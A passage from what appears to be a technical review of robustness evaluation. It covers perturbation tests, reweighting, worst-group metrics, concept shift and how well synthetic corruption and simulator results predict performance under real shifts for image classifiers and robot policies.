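| Pakdamansavoji, seed check on MoDE | 3 | 486 cases |

For the standard tasks, Chen and colleagues normally freeze the last checkpoint of each training run and use one evaluation seed for every policy, which leaves little room for choosing a favourable result. One algorithm, RFQI, follows its own rule and selects its best checkpoint, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the rest. On the humanoid and drawer tasks, Chen and colleagues first average the episodes within each training run, then report the mean and standard deviation across runs. This correctly treats the trained policies as the units of analysis.

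Three training seeds can be enough to show a very large effect. In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies that received a new observation every 0.1 seconds, then tested them at half that rate. One task was to hold down a button for about three seconds. With a standard memory, success fell from 42.7% to 4.7%, while a new memory that tracks elapsed time reached 94.7% at the slower rate. Each figure is an average over three seeds with 50 trials each, but the choice of seeds is very unlikely to explain the 90-point gap between the two memories at the slower rate.

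Another comparison in the same experiment was much closer. π0.5 with Liang and colleagues' memory succeeded in 95.3% of the slower button trials, and a rival memory succeeded in 98.7%. That difference is five trials out of 150, which is too small to justify preferring the rival when each method has only three trained policies.

Readers can judge such results only if a study gives enough detail about its seeds. A report on a training method should include:

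- the number of independent training runs, and whether they repeat pretraining or only fine-tuning
- the clean and perturbed score of every run, including any that failed
- the rule for choosing checkpoints and the data it used
- the number of evaluation seeds, and whether all models shared them
- the meaning of every "±" and the units behind every interval

The last item prevents a common misreading. In D'Amour and colleagues' result of 75.9% ± 0.11, the 0.11 is the standard deviation between models. The standard error of the average of their 50 models is about 0.016 points, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of seven.

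## Which real-world changes an input perturbation can imitate

A perturbation test alters only the inputs, so it can imitate only some real-world changes. Writing out the distribution of the perturbed data shows which ones.

### What replacing the input does to the data

Let P(x, y) be the distribution of the original test data. The evaluator draws an item (x, y), replaces x with x′ = T(x) and keeps y. Many operators are partly random, so let K(x′|x) be the probability that T turns x into x′. The perturbed data then have the distribution

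P_T(x′, y) = Σ K(x′|x) P(x, y)

where the sum runs over all original inputs x.

Summing this over x′ gives P_T(y) = P(y), so the class frequencies stay the same. If a tenth of the original X-rays show pneumonia, a tenth of the blurred ones do too. This assumes each original yields exactly one perturbed item. An evaluator who discards items on which an operator fails may accidentally change the class frequencies.

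Every perturbed item also keeps the label of some original item, so these tests can't test the model on new kinds of objects or questions. Even if a perturbation pasted a motorcycle into the background of a street scene, "motorcycle" would never be the correct answer unless the original data had items labeled "motorcycle".

The relation of answer to input may or may not survive. For a given perturbed input,

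P_T(y|x′) = Σ P(y|x) P_T(x|x′)

which averages the answers over all the originals that could have become x′. If those originals share one answer, x′ has that answer too. But if a blurred picture could equally have been a wolf or a husky, the blur has destroyed information that the task needs, and nobody can tell from the picture which label is right.

An operator can also break the relation between input and label without destroying any information. Flipping a handwritten "b" from left to right produces a "d", so the stored label "b" is wrong for the new image, even though flipping it back recovers the original.

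The size of a change does not show whether the label still applies. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a perturbation safe if the true label stays the same and unsafe if the label changes. They altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same maximum change to any pixel value. The picture still showed a rose hip after noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth alteration turned it into a picture of a different class.

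They therefore measure how far a perturbation δ moves an image towards other classes:

d(x, δ) = max over u of ⟨δ, u⟩ / g(x, u)

Here u is a direction that eventually leads to another class, ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image in that direction, and g is the distance to the point where the label changes. Negative values count as zero. In practice, the directions are estimated from training images of other classes. Noise, blur and compression score low on this measure even when they change the pixels a lot. The definition assumes that every image has exactly one true label, so it does not cover images too damaged for anyone to label.

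### When noise makes the task impossible

Suppose an image consists of a single pixel, with brightness 0.4 for class A and 0.6 for class B, and the two classes are equally common. On clean images, a model that answers "B" when the brightness is above 0.5 and "A" otherwise is always right. If the evaluator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this rule is still the best one, but its accuracy falls to Φ(0.1/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

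| Noise level σ | Best possible accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 97.7 |
| 0.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 57.9 |

No model can do better, because some A pixels now look exactly like B pixels. If a model scores 80% at σ = 0.1, about 16 of the 20 points it lost were unavoidable.

Models can recognise larger objects under much stronger noise, so noise that makes a distant bird unrecognisable can leave a nearby bus easy to identify. If 100 pixels share the same brightness and each gets independent noise, a model can average them, which reduces the noise by a factor of 10. At σ = 0.5, this raises the best possible accuracy from 57.9% to 97.7%.

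The general formula for the best possible accuracy is

A*(T) = Σ max over y of P_T(x′, y)

with the sum over all perturbed inputs. Nobody can calculate this for real photographs, because it requires the full distribution of images. Any model or person that does well on the perturbed items shows, apart from sampling error, that A* is at least that high. The retrained model of Vasiljevic and colleagues did this for blur. Poor scores are much weaker evidence, since a better model might still succeed.

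Some evaluators leave out the strongest perturbations. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal image representations, excludes ImageNet-C's severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object.

Human performance can help decide how strong a perturbation should get, but it is an imperfect guide. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed 7,718 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose one of 16 categories. They measured damage on a scale from 0, the original image, to 1, where no visual information remains according to a standard formula. People's accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly beyond a turning point, which for noise was at about 0.8. Under Gaussian noise, three of the models did better than people above 0.85,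 so the images still contained information that most people could no longer use. People might also have done better with more time.

### Changes that an operator imitates well or in part

An operator imitates a real change most faithfully when that change, like the operator, acts on a finished input. Compression is the clearest case, because the evaluator can run the same compression program, at the same setting, that the deployed system will use. But weather affects the scene before anyone takes the photograph, and it changes more than visibility.

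| Real change | How well | What an operator reproduces | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Well | The exact damage from a known program | Unknown earlier rounds of compression |
| Sensor noise | Well | Random errors in pixel values | The camera's own noise reduction |
| Typos | Well | Slips at a chosen rate | Which words people actually mistype |
| Weather | In part | Haze, snow or rain in front of the scene | Wet roads, headlights, fewer pedestrians |
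| Lighting | In part | Brightness and colour | Shadows and reflections, without a 3D model |
| Viewpoint | In part | Small camera movements | Sides of objects that the photograph never showed |
| Writing style | In part | Casual or formal wording | What such writers ask about and leave out |

Operators that only partly imitate a real-world change alter appearance but keep content, whereas in the world the two change together. Adding fog to an image of a sunny street leaves the cyclists in place, although many would have stayed at home in real fog. Rewriting a doctor's question in casual English does not make it one that a worried parent would ask. A full 3D model of the scene, like those Kar and colleagues used for some of their corruptions, imitates changes in lighting and viewpoint better.

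Even a perturbation that closely imitates a real change must be applied at realistic severities. A camera in use produces many slightly noisy images and few ruined ones. Shen and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise almost entirely skips the milder half of their damage scale, and that its motion blur covers only a third of it. These gaps can affect comparisons between models. One classifier beat a related one on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but did worse over the full range. An evaluator who knows which camera the model will be used with can measure how noisy its images usually are and weight the severities to match.

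### Changes beyond an operator's reach

A perturbation test cannot imitate concept shift, in which the correct answers for the same inputs change, because it keeps the original answers by design. An evaluator could relabel the items by hand, but would need to know the new answers and would have no need to perturb the inputs.

Input perturbations cannot imitate the arrival of new classes, because every label comes from the original data. New populations are nearly as hard to imitate. A perturbation can darken a photograph of a kitchen in Boston, but it cannot turn it into a photograph of a kitchen in Nairobi, with different appliances and food. An image generator could draw the Nairobi kitchen, but the picture would reflect what the generator learned about Nairobi, and somebody would still have to check the label.

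People also adapt to a system once it is in use. Spammers reword their messages after a filter blocks them, so later inputs depend on the model's earlier decisions. A perturbation operator chosen before the test cannot reproduce this dependence. If a model serves a small group of users badly, they may also leave, and later data will then contain even fewer of them. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) cites research on feedback loops in which serving a small group badly has lasting consequences for that group.

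Changing how developers gather training data produces a different model, which needs its own test. Changing how a hospital records an existing model's inputs may also change how those inputs relate to the answer. For example, if the hospital stops measuring everyone's blood pressure and measures only patients who look ill, a missing value becomes a sign of good health. An evaluator who deletes blood-pressure readings at random would imitate the missing values but not their link to good health.

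### Reweighting the test items

Some of the changes that perturbation cannot produce are still testable without new data or retraining. The evaluator leaves the inputs alone and changes how much each item counts:

Accuracy = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = q(zᵢ) / p(zᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 otherwise, and zᵢ is the item's group. The share of that group is p in the test set and q in the conditions the evaluator wants to imitate. This produces label shift if the groups are the classes, and a shift between subgroups if they are types of camera, regions or age bands.

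Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are sick. It correctly flags 90 of the sick patients and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy ones. Its accuracy is 94.5%, and 67% of the patients it flags are sick. To imitate a clinic where only 1% of patients are sick, the evaluator gives each sick patient a weight of 0.1 and each healthy one a weight of 1.1. Accuracy barely changes, at about 95%, but the share of flagged patients who are sick falls to 15%. Blurring the scans could not have revealed this drop, because one patient in ten would still have been sick.

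Reweighting assumes that the members of each group look the same in the new conditions as in the test set. It cannot represent a group with no test items, and it is imprecise for a group with few. If only 10 of 1,000 photographs show night scenes, and the evaluator makes them count for half the score, the result is about as precise as an unweighted score from 40 photographs. An evaluator can also easily combine reweighting with perturbation, for example by blurring every photograph and then giving night scenes more weight, using the same weights for the clean and blurred scores.

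### The worst group of a given size

An evaluator may not know which groups will become more common. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore search for the group on which a fixed model does worst, among all groups that make up at least a share α of the data. They first choose attributes Z, such as age and race, and define μ(Z) as the model's average loss for people with those attributes. The worst-case performance is

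W_α = max over Q of E_Q[μ(Z)], where P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ and a ≥ α

P is the distribution of the attributes in the whole population, Q is their distribution in a subgroup that makes up a fraction a of the population, and Q′ is their distribution among everyone else. The maximum is the average of μ(Z) over the α share of the population where μ(Z) is worst.

For example, suppose a test set contains five equally common combinations of camera and lighting, with error rates of 4%, 6%, 10%, 20% and 35%. The overall error rate is 15%. With α at 20%, the worst group is the last combination, with an error rate of 35%. With α at 40%, it is the last two together, at 27.5%. With α at 30%, it contains all of the last combination and half of the one before:

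(0.20 × 35% + 0.10 × 20%) / 0.30 = 30%

The evaluator can also set a maximum acceptable error rate and find the smallest α that meets it. If the maximum is 25%, α is about 47% here. Every group that makes up at least that share of the data has an error rate of 25% or less, but some smaller groups exceed 25%. A more robust model would have a lower α.

The choice of Z strongly affects the result. If the evaluator sorted single items instead of groups, the worst 20% would contain every mistake, and an overall error rate of 15% would become 75%, even if the mistakes were random. But a single broad attribute can hide a badly served group. Li, Namkoong and Xia studied a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either alone. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over,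 they set α at 5%, the share of the smallest such group.

When Z has many possible values, few patients share exactly the same one, so the evaluator has to estimate μ(Z). Li, Namkoong and Xia keep the model under test frozen and train a second model to predict its loss from the attributes. They then calculate the worst-case average on separate data, correcting for errors in the second model's predictions.

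A high worst-case loss, like a drop in performance under strong noise, may not be due to a flaw in the model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical predictions, notes that the best achievable performance differs between groups of patients. Its estimates for small groups were also imprecise. Searching for the worst of many small groups makes this imprecision more serious, because the search tends to pick a group that did badly by chance in the sample.

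### BREEDS and groups missing from training

Reweighting changes the proportions of groups the model has already seen. Testing on unseen groups usually requires training a new model without them. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) merged ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "dog", and randomly divided the original classes within each broad class between training and testing. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise a Dalmatian as a dog.

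An evaluator cannot run this test on an off-the-shelf ImageNet classifier because the classifier was trained on all the breeds. The evaluator can group its predictions into broad classes and give rare breeds more weight, but the weighting changes only how frequent the breeds are.

ImageNet's hierarchy was a poor basis for the groups because it organises classes by word meaning. For example, it places umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", although they look nothing alike. Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by appearance and built four tests, each with 13 to 30 broad classes. To check that the groups made visual sense, they showed people training images from two unnamed groups and asked them to sort new images into those groups. People's accuracy fell only slightly when the new images came from subclasses missing from the training images.

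Models lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases. Retraining only the last layer on the new subclasses recovered part of the lost accuracy, so the networks had learned some features useful for those subclasses but did not combine them correctly.

Santurkar and colleagues also trained some models with methods meant to protect against altered pixels, including random noise, erased patches and adversarial changes. The best of these methods raised the share of accuracy that models kept on new subclasses by at most a few percentage points. A model's resistance to damaged images is therefore a poor guide to whether it will recognise an unfamiliar breed in a sharp image.

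### How often the answers themselves change

For pictures, we can often reasonably assume that the label stays the same, because people usually assign it by looking at the picture. The columns in a table of data, however, may leave out things that affect the label. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Their benchmark, WhyShift, compares different states, cities and years using five datasets from US census and traffic records.

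To find out why accuracy fell, they split each drop into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a changed relation of answer to input. The method concentrates on inputs that are common in both places, using the density

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the two places. This is large only where both are large. Comparing the model's errors on these shared inputs, first with one place's answers and then with the other's, isolates the effect of the changed relation. The rest of the drop comes from the different mix of inputs.

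| Training data, then test data | What the model predicts | Drop (points) | Share of drop from a changed relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89 |
| Mississippi, Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 | 82 |
| New York City, Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100 |
| Nebraska, Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62 |
| California, Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60 |
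| New York in 2010, New York in 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13 |
| Mostly younger Californians, mostly older ones | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by sampling so that mainly the inputs would change. The others occurred naturally. They report that a changed relation caused over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, but their introduction gives 80% for what seems to be the same result. They also give 169 as both the number of pairs above the 8-point threshold and the number of all possible pairs in the main settings, so the exact share is uncertain. By either percentage, a changed relation was the usual cause of large losses in these datasets.

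Perturbing Californian census records would not reveal that someone with the same recorded education, job and hours is less likely to earn $50,000 in Puerto Rico. An evaluator might add errors to people's ages or working hours, but each record would keep the income that person earned in California.

Liu and colleagues traced much of that difference to a missing column, English proficiency. Most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, and the largest differences were among educated people in jobs that depend on communication. When the researchers added the column and retrained the model, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The relation had looked unstable largely because the data lacked this column. Adding it did not significantly improve results in South Dakota, so a fix for one place may not help in another.

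Other evidence from tabular data points to a different cause. Across TableShift's 15 tasks, Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy fell more where class frequencies had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7), but they found no clear link with concept shift. The studies use different datasets and measures, and the two explanations overlap. If the same kind of person becomes less likely to earn $50,000, high earners also become rarer, so a changed relation between features and label can show up as a change in class frequencies. An operator that keeps every label reproduces neither change, while reweighting can reproduce the new frequencies but not the new relation.

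This problem is less common in images and text, but it can still occur there. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which tests 7,650 shifts between places in census data, draws the same contrast between images and tables. It adds that when the relation between inputs and labels changes, the original data may contain little information about the new conditions.

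A modest labelled sample from the new place can reveal a drop in accuracy that no alteration of the old data would show. With 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico, the standard error of a frozen model's accuracy would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a drop of 10 points.

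## Whether perturbation results predict performance under real shifts

Evaluators often use perturbation tests to estimate how a model will perform on real data that nobody has collected yet. Researchers can check these estimates by testing the same group of models on both artificially altered inputs and real inputs from changed conditions, then measuring how well the first scores predict the second. For language models, this could mean comparing scores on generated typos with scores on real user mistakes. For robots, it usually means comparing results in a simulator with results on a physical arm.

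Published studies have found anything from almost no connection between perturbation results and performance under real shifts to a very close one. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies treat clean accuracy differently and use artificial changes that resemble the real shift to different degrees.

### Corruptions and newly collected photographs

In their 2020 study of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. The synthetic shifts included 38 image corruptions, adversarial changes and pictures repainted in other styles. The seven natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and frames from videos.

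Scores on corrupted and naturally shifted images could correlate just because both rise with clean accuracy, so Taori and colleagues compared the models' effective robustness, which is their accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts. They fitted the prediction line to 78 models with standard training. If a natural test set covered only some of ImageNet's classes, they calculated clean accuracy on the same classes.

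They then tested whether models that beat the line on corrupted images also beat it on ImageNetV2. Among the models with special robustness training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24, so one kind of robustness accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. They reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts.

Among the standard models, by contrast, clean accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Someone choosing between two standard models for such photographs would have learned more from their clean accuracy than from their robustness to blur and noise.

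The correlation on ImageNetV2 is low partly because effective robustness varied so little there, from about −1 to 2 points, compared with a range of roughly 20 points on corrupted images. With so little variation to predict, chance errors of a few tenths of a point can make a real relationship look weaker. These errors matter less on the shifts where models differed more.

The average over all corruptions also hides differences between them. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted accuracy on the newly collected datasets better than most corruptions did, but models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. So a corruption can help predict which models will do well even if training on it doesn't help.

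Some training on altered images did transfer to real shifts. A model trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which both change the texture and appearance of training images, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. The methods may have helped more here than on ImageNetV2 because artists also change texture and appearance.

The main exception to the negative result was training on larger and more varied datasets. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while a standard model with the same clean accuracy would have lost 8.6. But extra data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

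Later models gained much more from varied data, as Fang and colleagues found with CLIP. This fits the exception Taori and colleagues reported earlier. These results don't show whether corruption tests predict how such models perform under real shifts, which would require testing the same models on both.

### Artificial and real bad weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel of a picture to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather, mostly in German cities.

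The synthetic test applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3 to Cityscapes images. The real test used ACDC, a collection of similar street scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow. A model's score on each test was the overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones, averaged over the classes. The correlation between the two scores was then calculated across models.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Variation explained (%) |
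|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 | 58 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions can reliably replace real ones when comparing models, so researchers do not need to photograph shifted conditions. But the results in the lower rows of the table are a good reason to keep collecting real images of fog and darkness.

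A corruption's name is evidently a poor guide to what it predicts. Artificial frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice on the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The brightness corruption is an odd stand-in for night because its standard version makes pictures lighter.

These correlations compare raw scores, with no correction for clean accuracy. Let *a* be the correlation between clean and corrupted scores, and *b* the correlation between clean and real bad-weather scores. If clean accuracy is the only link between the two shifted scores, and the relations are linear, the correlation between them is

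r = a × b

With *a* and *b* both at 0.87, this gives 0.76, almost exactly the overall figure. Such a strong shared dependence is plausible because the models range from UNet, a 2015 design, to InternImage, from 2023, and a much better model will usually do better in every condition.

A partial correlation would test this explanation:

r_partial = (r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

The partial correlation measures how closely the two shifted scores agree among models with the same clean score. With r at 0.759 and *a* and *b* both at 0.7, it is 0.53, and corruption tests would help a good deal in predicting performance in real bad weather, beyond what clean accuracy already predicts. With *a* and *b* at 0.9, it is −0.27, and a model that resisted corruption unusually well for its clean score would tend to do slightly worse in real bad weather. The overall correlation is the same in both cases,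 so we cannot tell from it whether the corruption test was worth running.

The study lists only 26 combinations of design and size trained on Cityscapes, which also limits the precision. Treating these as independent gives rough 95% intervals of 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.05 to 0.65 for fog. The difference between snow and fog is therefore fairly secure, but many of the models are closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger. The study also used only severity 3, and a stronger or weaker artificial fog might have matched real fog better.

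### Choosing corruptions that predict better

If some corruptions predict performance under real shifts better than others, a well-chosen suite should predict it better than an arbitrary one. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this idea with 40 candidate corruptions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*.

They began by finding corruptions that duplicate each other. For each pair, they compared a classifier trained on each corruption with a third trained only on clean images. They counted two corruptions as overlapping if training on either one also protected against the other. They then grouped the candidates by overlap into six categories: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage such as noise, colour distortions, and a mixed group. Across 21 classifiers, the average correlation between two corruptions was 0.67 within a category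 and 0.10 between categories.

They then built thousands of random suites and measured how well each predicted the loss of accuracy on five natural test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. For suites of six corruptions, the average correlation rose from 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories to 0.716 when they came from all six. Using three corruptions from each category raised it to 0.748. For suites of twelve, the average correlation fell from 0.740 when each category supplied the same number of corruptions to 0.680 when the numbers were most uneven.

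The better of the two established suites, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, averaged 0.702. The balanced suites' gain of 0.046 over that is small for a comparison based on 21 classifiers. Their advantage was clearer on sketches, where they averaged 0.725 and neither established suite exceeded 0.641. On ImageNetV2, the established suites did better, with 0.857 and 0.920 compared with 0.785 for the balanced suites. Laugros and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

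Clean accuracy may explain both this result and its contrast with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues measure robustness as clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy. Subtracting clean accuracy does not remove its influence, because better classifiers usually lose fewer points. Suppose one ordinary classifier falls from 80% to 68% and another from 90% to 80%. They lose 12 and 10 points, although neither is unusually robust. Across many such classifiers, the losses on two shifts would correlate strongly just because both shrink as clean accuracy rises, even though every classifier would have zero effective robustness.

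Laugros and colleagues recognise that losses are comparable only between models with similar clean accuracy, and say that their models meet this condition. But their set runs from the small ResNet-18 to a very large network pretrained on extra data, so the differences in clean accuracy can hardly be negligible. ImageNet-A complicates the comparison further because it contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Classifiers no more accurate than that ResNet-50 therefore score close to chance, while for better ones each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

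Their advice to draw on many kinds of corruption in equal numbers is still sensible. A real shift usually changes several properties of a picture at once, and a suite made mostly of noise would test only one of them. It remains uncertain how much a balanced suite improves predictions of performance under real shifts beyond what clean accuracy already provides.

### Predicting accuracy on photographed screens and prints

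Wei and colleagues did compare corruption results with clean accuracy. Their 44 classifiers include much newer models, such as versions of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, as well as older networks such as AlexNet. They used their screen and print recaptures as the real shift.

They divided the classifiers into ten groups, such as the SigLIP models or those trained on LAION. They fitted a statistical model to nine groups, relating test results to accuracy on the recaptured photographs, and used it to predict the accuracy of the classifiers in the tenth. They repeated this with each group as the one predicted, first using only clean accuracy and then adding results from nine kinds of synthetic corruption. The table gives the average prediction error, in percentage points, for mild recapture conditions.

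| Recaptured from | Error using clean accuracy | Error after adding corruption results | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 4.87 | 2.69 | 2.18 (0.68 to 4.40) |
| Prints | 6.62 | 3.03 | 3.58 (1.54 to 6.87) |

Corruption results therefore provided useful information beyond clean accuracy. This is better evidence for synthetic testing than a high raw correlation, because the analysis accounted for clean accuracy first.

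The added information included the classifiers' confidence on clean and corrupted images as well as their accuracy on corrupted ones, so the gain cannot be attributed to that accuracy alone. The method also needs real results from other classifiers under the same conditions. Someone therefore has to take photographs under those conditions once, though an evaluator can then avoid repeating the work for each new classifier.

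This result is compatible with the negative finding on ImageNetV2. A photographed screen shows the same dog in the same pose as the original file, but the colours, sharpness and lighting differ, and these are the properties that corruptions alter. ImageNetV2 contains pictures of different dogs, chosen by different people. Corruption tests seem to predict performance better when image quality drops than when the content of the pictures changes, although the two studies also differ in their models and statistics.

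### Finding the images that will fail

An evaluator may want to know which images an existing classifier will get wrong in real conditions. Wei and colleagues asked whether synthetic tests can show which ones to photograph first.

For each classifier, they started with the images it labeled correctly when clean. They altered each image in 18 ways, using the nine corruptions at two severities, and averaged the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. They counted the images with the lowest averages as the riskiest, then calculated what share of all real failures fell among the riskiest 20%.

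Suppose a classifier labels 400 clean images correctly but would get 60 of them wrong if they were photographed from a screen. The evaluator can photograph only 80. Choosing images at random would find about 12 of the 60 failures. Choosing the images with the lowest clean confidence would find about 35 at the average rate in the study, and using the synthetic ranking would find about 40.

| Recaptured from | Conditions | Failures found using clean confidence (%) | Failures found using corruptions (%) |
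|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | Mild | 57.8 | 67.2 |
| Screens | Severe | 24.1 | 25.4 |
| Screens | Extreme | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| Prints | Mild | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Prints | Severe | 24.8 | 27.4 |
| Prints | Extreme | 20.3 | 20.4 |

Conditions count as mild if the classifiers' average accuracy is at least 40%, and as extreme if it is below 20%. Under mild conditions, the synthetic ranking found about nine percentage points more of the failures than clean confidence did, on both screens and prints. Moving or distorting the images and changing their brightness curves worked less well than corrupting them. With the same number of altered copies, these changes found 60% of failures on screens and 37% on prints, hardly more than clean confidence did.

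The gain almost disappears under extreme conditions, partly because so many images fail. If 96% fail, even a perfect choice of 20% of the images can contain only about 21% of the failures. The ranking also gets worse. Under mild print conditions, an image that fails has an 80% chance of ranking as riskier than one that survives. Under extreme print conditions, the chance falls to 51%, about what a random ranking would give.

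Wei and colleagues tested whether the method was only picking out difficult classes. They swapped risk scores between images of the same class, so that one dog image received another dog image's score. The chance of ranking a failure above a survivor fell from about 85% to 55% for screens and from 80% to 58% for prints. The useful information in the scores was therefore mostly about the individual image rather than its class.

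They first explored the method on the same images they used to evaluate it, which can make a result look too good. However, the advantage under mild conditions remained when they swapped the roles of the two halves of the data. No one has yet reviewed the recaptured pictures, so some "failures" may be pictures in which nobody could recognise the object.

### Simulated and physical robots

A test that predicts real performance would be valuable in robotics because physical trials take time, need supervision and can break the robot. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) tested five robot-control models on 20 simulated tasks under 14 kinds of perturbation, then compared the results with those from similar changes to a physical setup. The simulated results explained 61% of the variation in the physical ones (R² = 0.614).

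The result may also depend on the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares each of three simulators with the same physical robot. It tests five vision-language-action models from the π0 and GR00T families on nine tabletop tasks, with four kinds of perturbation. The table shows how well each simulator's ranking of the five models matched their ranking on the robot, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

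| Simulator | Blur, contrast and light | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the physical robot tests for reworded instructions, but its ranking for visual changes was unrelated to the real one. GR00T N1.7 handled visual changes best on the physical robot, but VLA-Arena ranked it fourth. A simulator that predicts performance well under one kind of shift may not do so under another.

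With five policies, a high rank correlation can easily arise by chance, since two random rankings have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The physical scores are also imprecise. Each policy had only five attempts per task under each perturbation, or 45 attempts per perturbation across the nine tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Some apparent ranking mistakes may therefore be errors in the physical ranking.

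The study also compares which perturbations hurt performance most in the simulators and on the physical robot. On the robot, new objects hurt performance most, followed by layout changes, while wording and visual changes had much smaller effects. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance most and new objects were second, with a much smaller effect, so a developer relying on it might have worked on the wrong weakness.

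Briefly training the policies on data from REALM raised its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. A policy may fail in a simulator because the graphics differ from its training images, and brief training on simulated data reduces that problem. But this training also changes the policy's weights, so the simulated test no longer directly measures the original model.

*MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, reports closer agreement between simulated and physical results. It tests three policies in two kinds of scene, with and without changes to the target or its location, for 12 matched comparisons of 30 simulated and 30 physical attempts each. The simulated and physical results had a correlation of 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely. One policy, a version of GR00T N1.6, opened a drawer only after knocking over an object in its way, both in simulation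 and on the real robot. Some of the correlation may come from differences between the scenes, since a scene that is hard in simulation is probably also hard in reality, whichever policy is used.

### Choosing a training seed by its resistance to noise

A perturbation test can also help a developer choose among policies trained with the same recipe. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms in simulation to insert pegs, screw in table legs and assemble drawers. Different training seeds led to different strategies. Some policies turned a peg around by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation, but it needed precise timing and often failed on a physical arm.

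They therefore trained several policies, added random noise to each one's actions in simulation, and kept the policy that succeeded most often. They report that success under noise correlates well with success on hardware. This is plausible because real motors never carry out commands exactly, and a policy that relies on perfect timing should suffer from both motor error and simulated noise. But they give no figure for the correlation and no physical results for the policies they rejected, so readers can't judge how well the method works.

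Their published success rates also show that simulation can be very misleading about how difficult a task is. The figures below are for the final policies, which take camera images as input.

| Task | Success in simulation (%) | Success on the physical arm (%) | Physical attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 55.5 | 85.4 | 41 |
| Leg twisting | 43.7 | 56.4 | 55 |
| Drawer assembly | 84.0 | 15.4 | 52 |

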